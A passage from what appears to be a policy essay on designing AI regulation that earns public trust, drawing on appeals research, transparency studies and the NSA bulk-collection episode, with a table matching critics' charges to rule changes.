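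Evidence that these changes win public support is mostly indirect. Conservatives in the Engagious groups accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation", but the British listeners liked a regulator with broad powers, so being specific may matter more than being narrow. On appeals, the UK report cites randomised trials, in areas from policing to tax administration, in which fair treatment and a chance to challenge decisions led people to accept even unfavourable ones. It finds much weaker evidence for citizens' assemblies and consultations, which tend to attract people who already trust the system and can deepen cynicism if officials ignore the results.

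Telling people about a problem can backfire if they can't do anything about it. In an analysis of more than 70 countries, Monika Bauhr and Marcia Grimes found that greater transparency in highly corrupt countries tended to produce resignation rather than demands for change. An AI regulator that publishes incident reports should therefore also say what it did about each incident.

American surveillance law shows how much these safeguards depend on one another, because court review and an expiry date achieved little there until the public had notice. From 2006, a secret court authorised the National Security Agency to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk under the Patriot Act. The court heard only the government's side, and Congress renewed the provision several times while most Americans knew nothing about the programme. After Edward Snowden revealed it in 2013, an independent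 federal board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The provision expired in June 2015, and Congress ended the bulk collection the next day.

Safeguards also have drawbacks. If a developer could release a model's weights while appealing a suspension, the government would gain nothing by winning the case. The suspension would therefore have to take effect first, with a quick hearing afterwards. Expiry dates may also prolong resistance, if Laurin and colleagues are right that people fight restrictions they think might end. That is a reason to let emergency orders expire quickly but keep routine duties, such as incident reporting, in force for longer.

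### When a critic's charge should change the rule

A rule should change when its text permits the abuse that a critic describes, whether or not anyone intends that abuse. The critic's motives don't matter to this decision. Google stood to gain from SOPA's defeat, but the bill's sponsor was still right to offer to drop the notice procedure.

| Charge | Evidence that it is right | Change that would answer it |
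|---|---|---|
| The rule takes away freedom | It restricts ordinary users more than the danger requires | Move the duty to developers, or restrict only the dangerous use |
| The rule serves its sponsor | Its costs fall mainly on rivals, or the sponsor picks its own evaluator | Redraw the thresholds, and have someone else choose and pay the evaluator |
| The developer is hoarding | It blocks competitors, or keeps a limit after the danger has passed | Publish the conditions for access and let an outside body hear appeals |
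| The controller is unaccountable | Officials can act without giving reasons or facing review | Require reasons, court review and regular renewal |

Some criticisms don't justify changing a rule. Sacks's comparison with the Department of Motor Vehicles doesn't fit SB 53, so California has no reason to amend the law in response, and supporters can answer by explaining what it requires. Other disputes are about values. An evaluator can estimate how much a limit on open weights reduces the risk of an attack, but legislators have to decide how much freedom to give up for that reduction, and they will sometimes decide against the safety campaigners.

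Legislators can also check their own judgement of a proposed power by imagining it in the hands of the official they trust least. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model, and every new president can appoint a new secretary. A legislator who would accept that power only under a president of their own party has found a weakness in the bill that better messaging won't fix.
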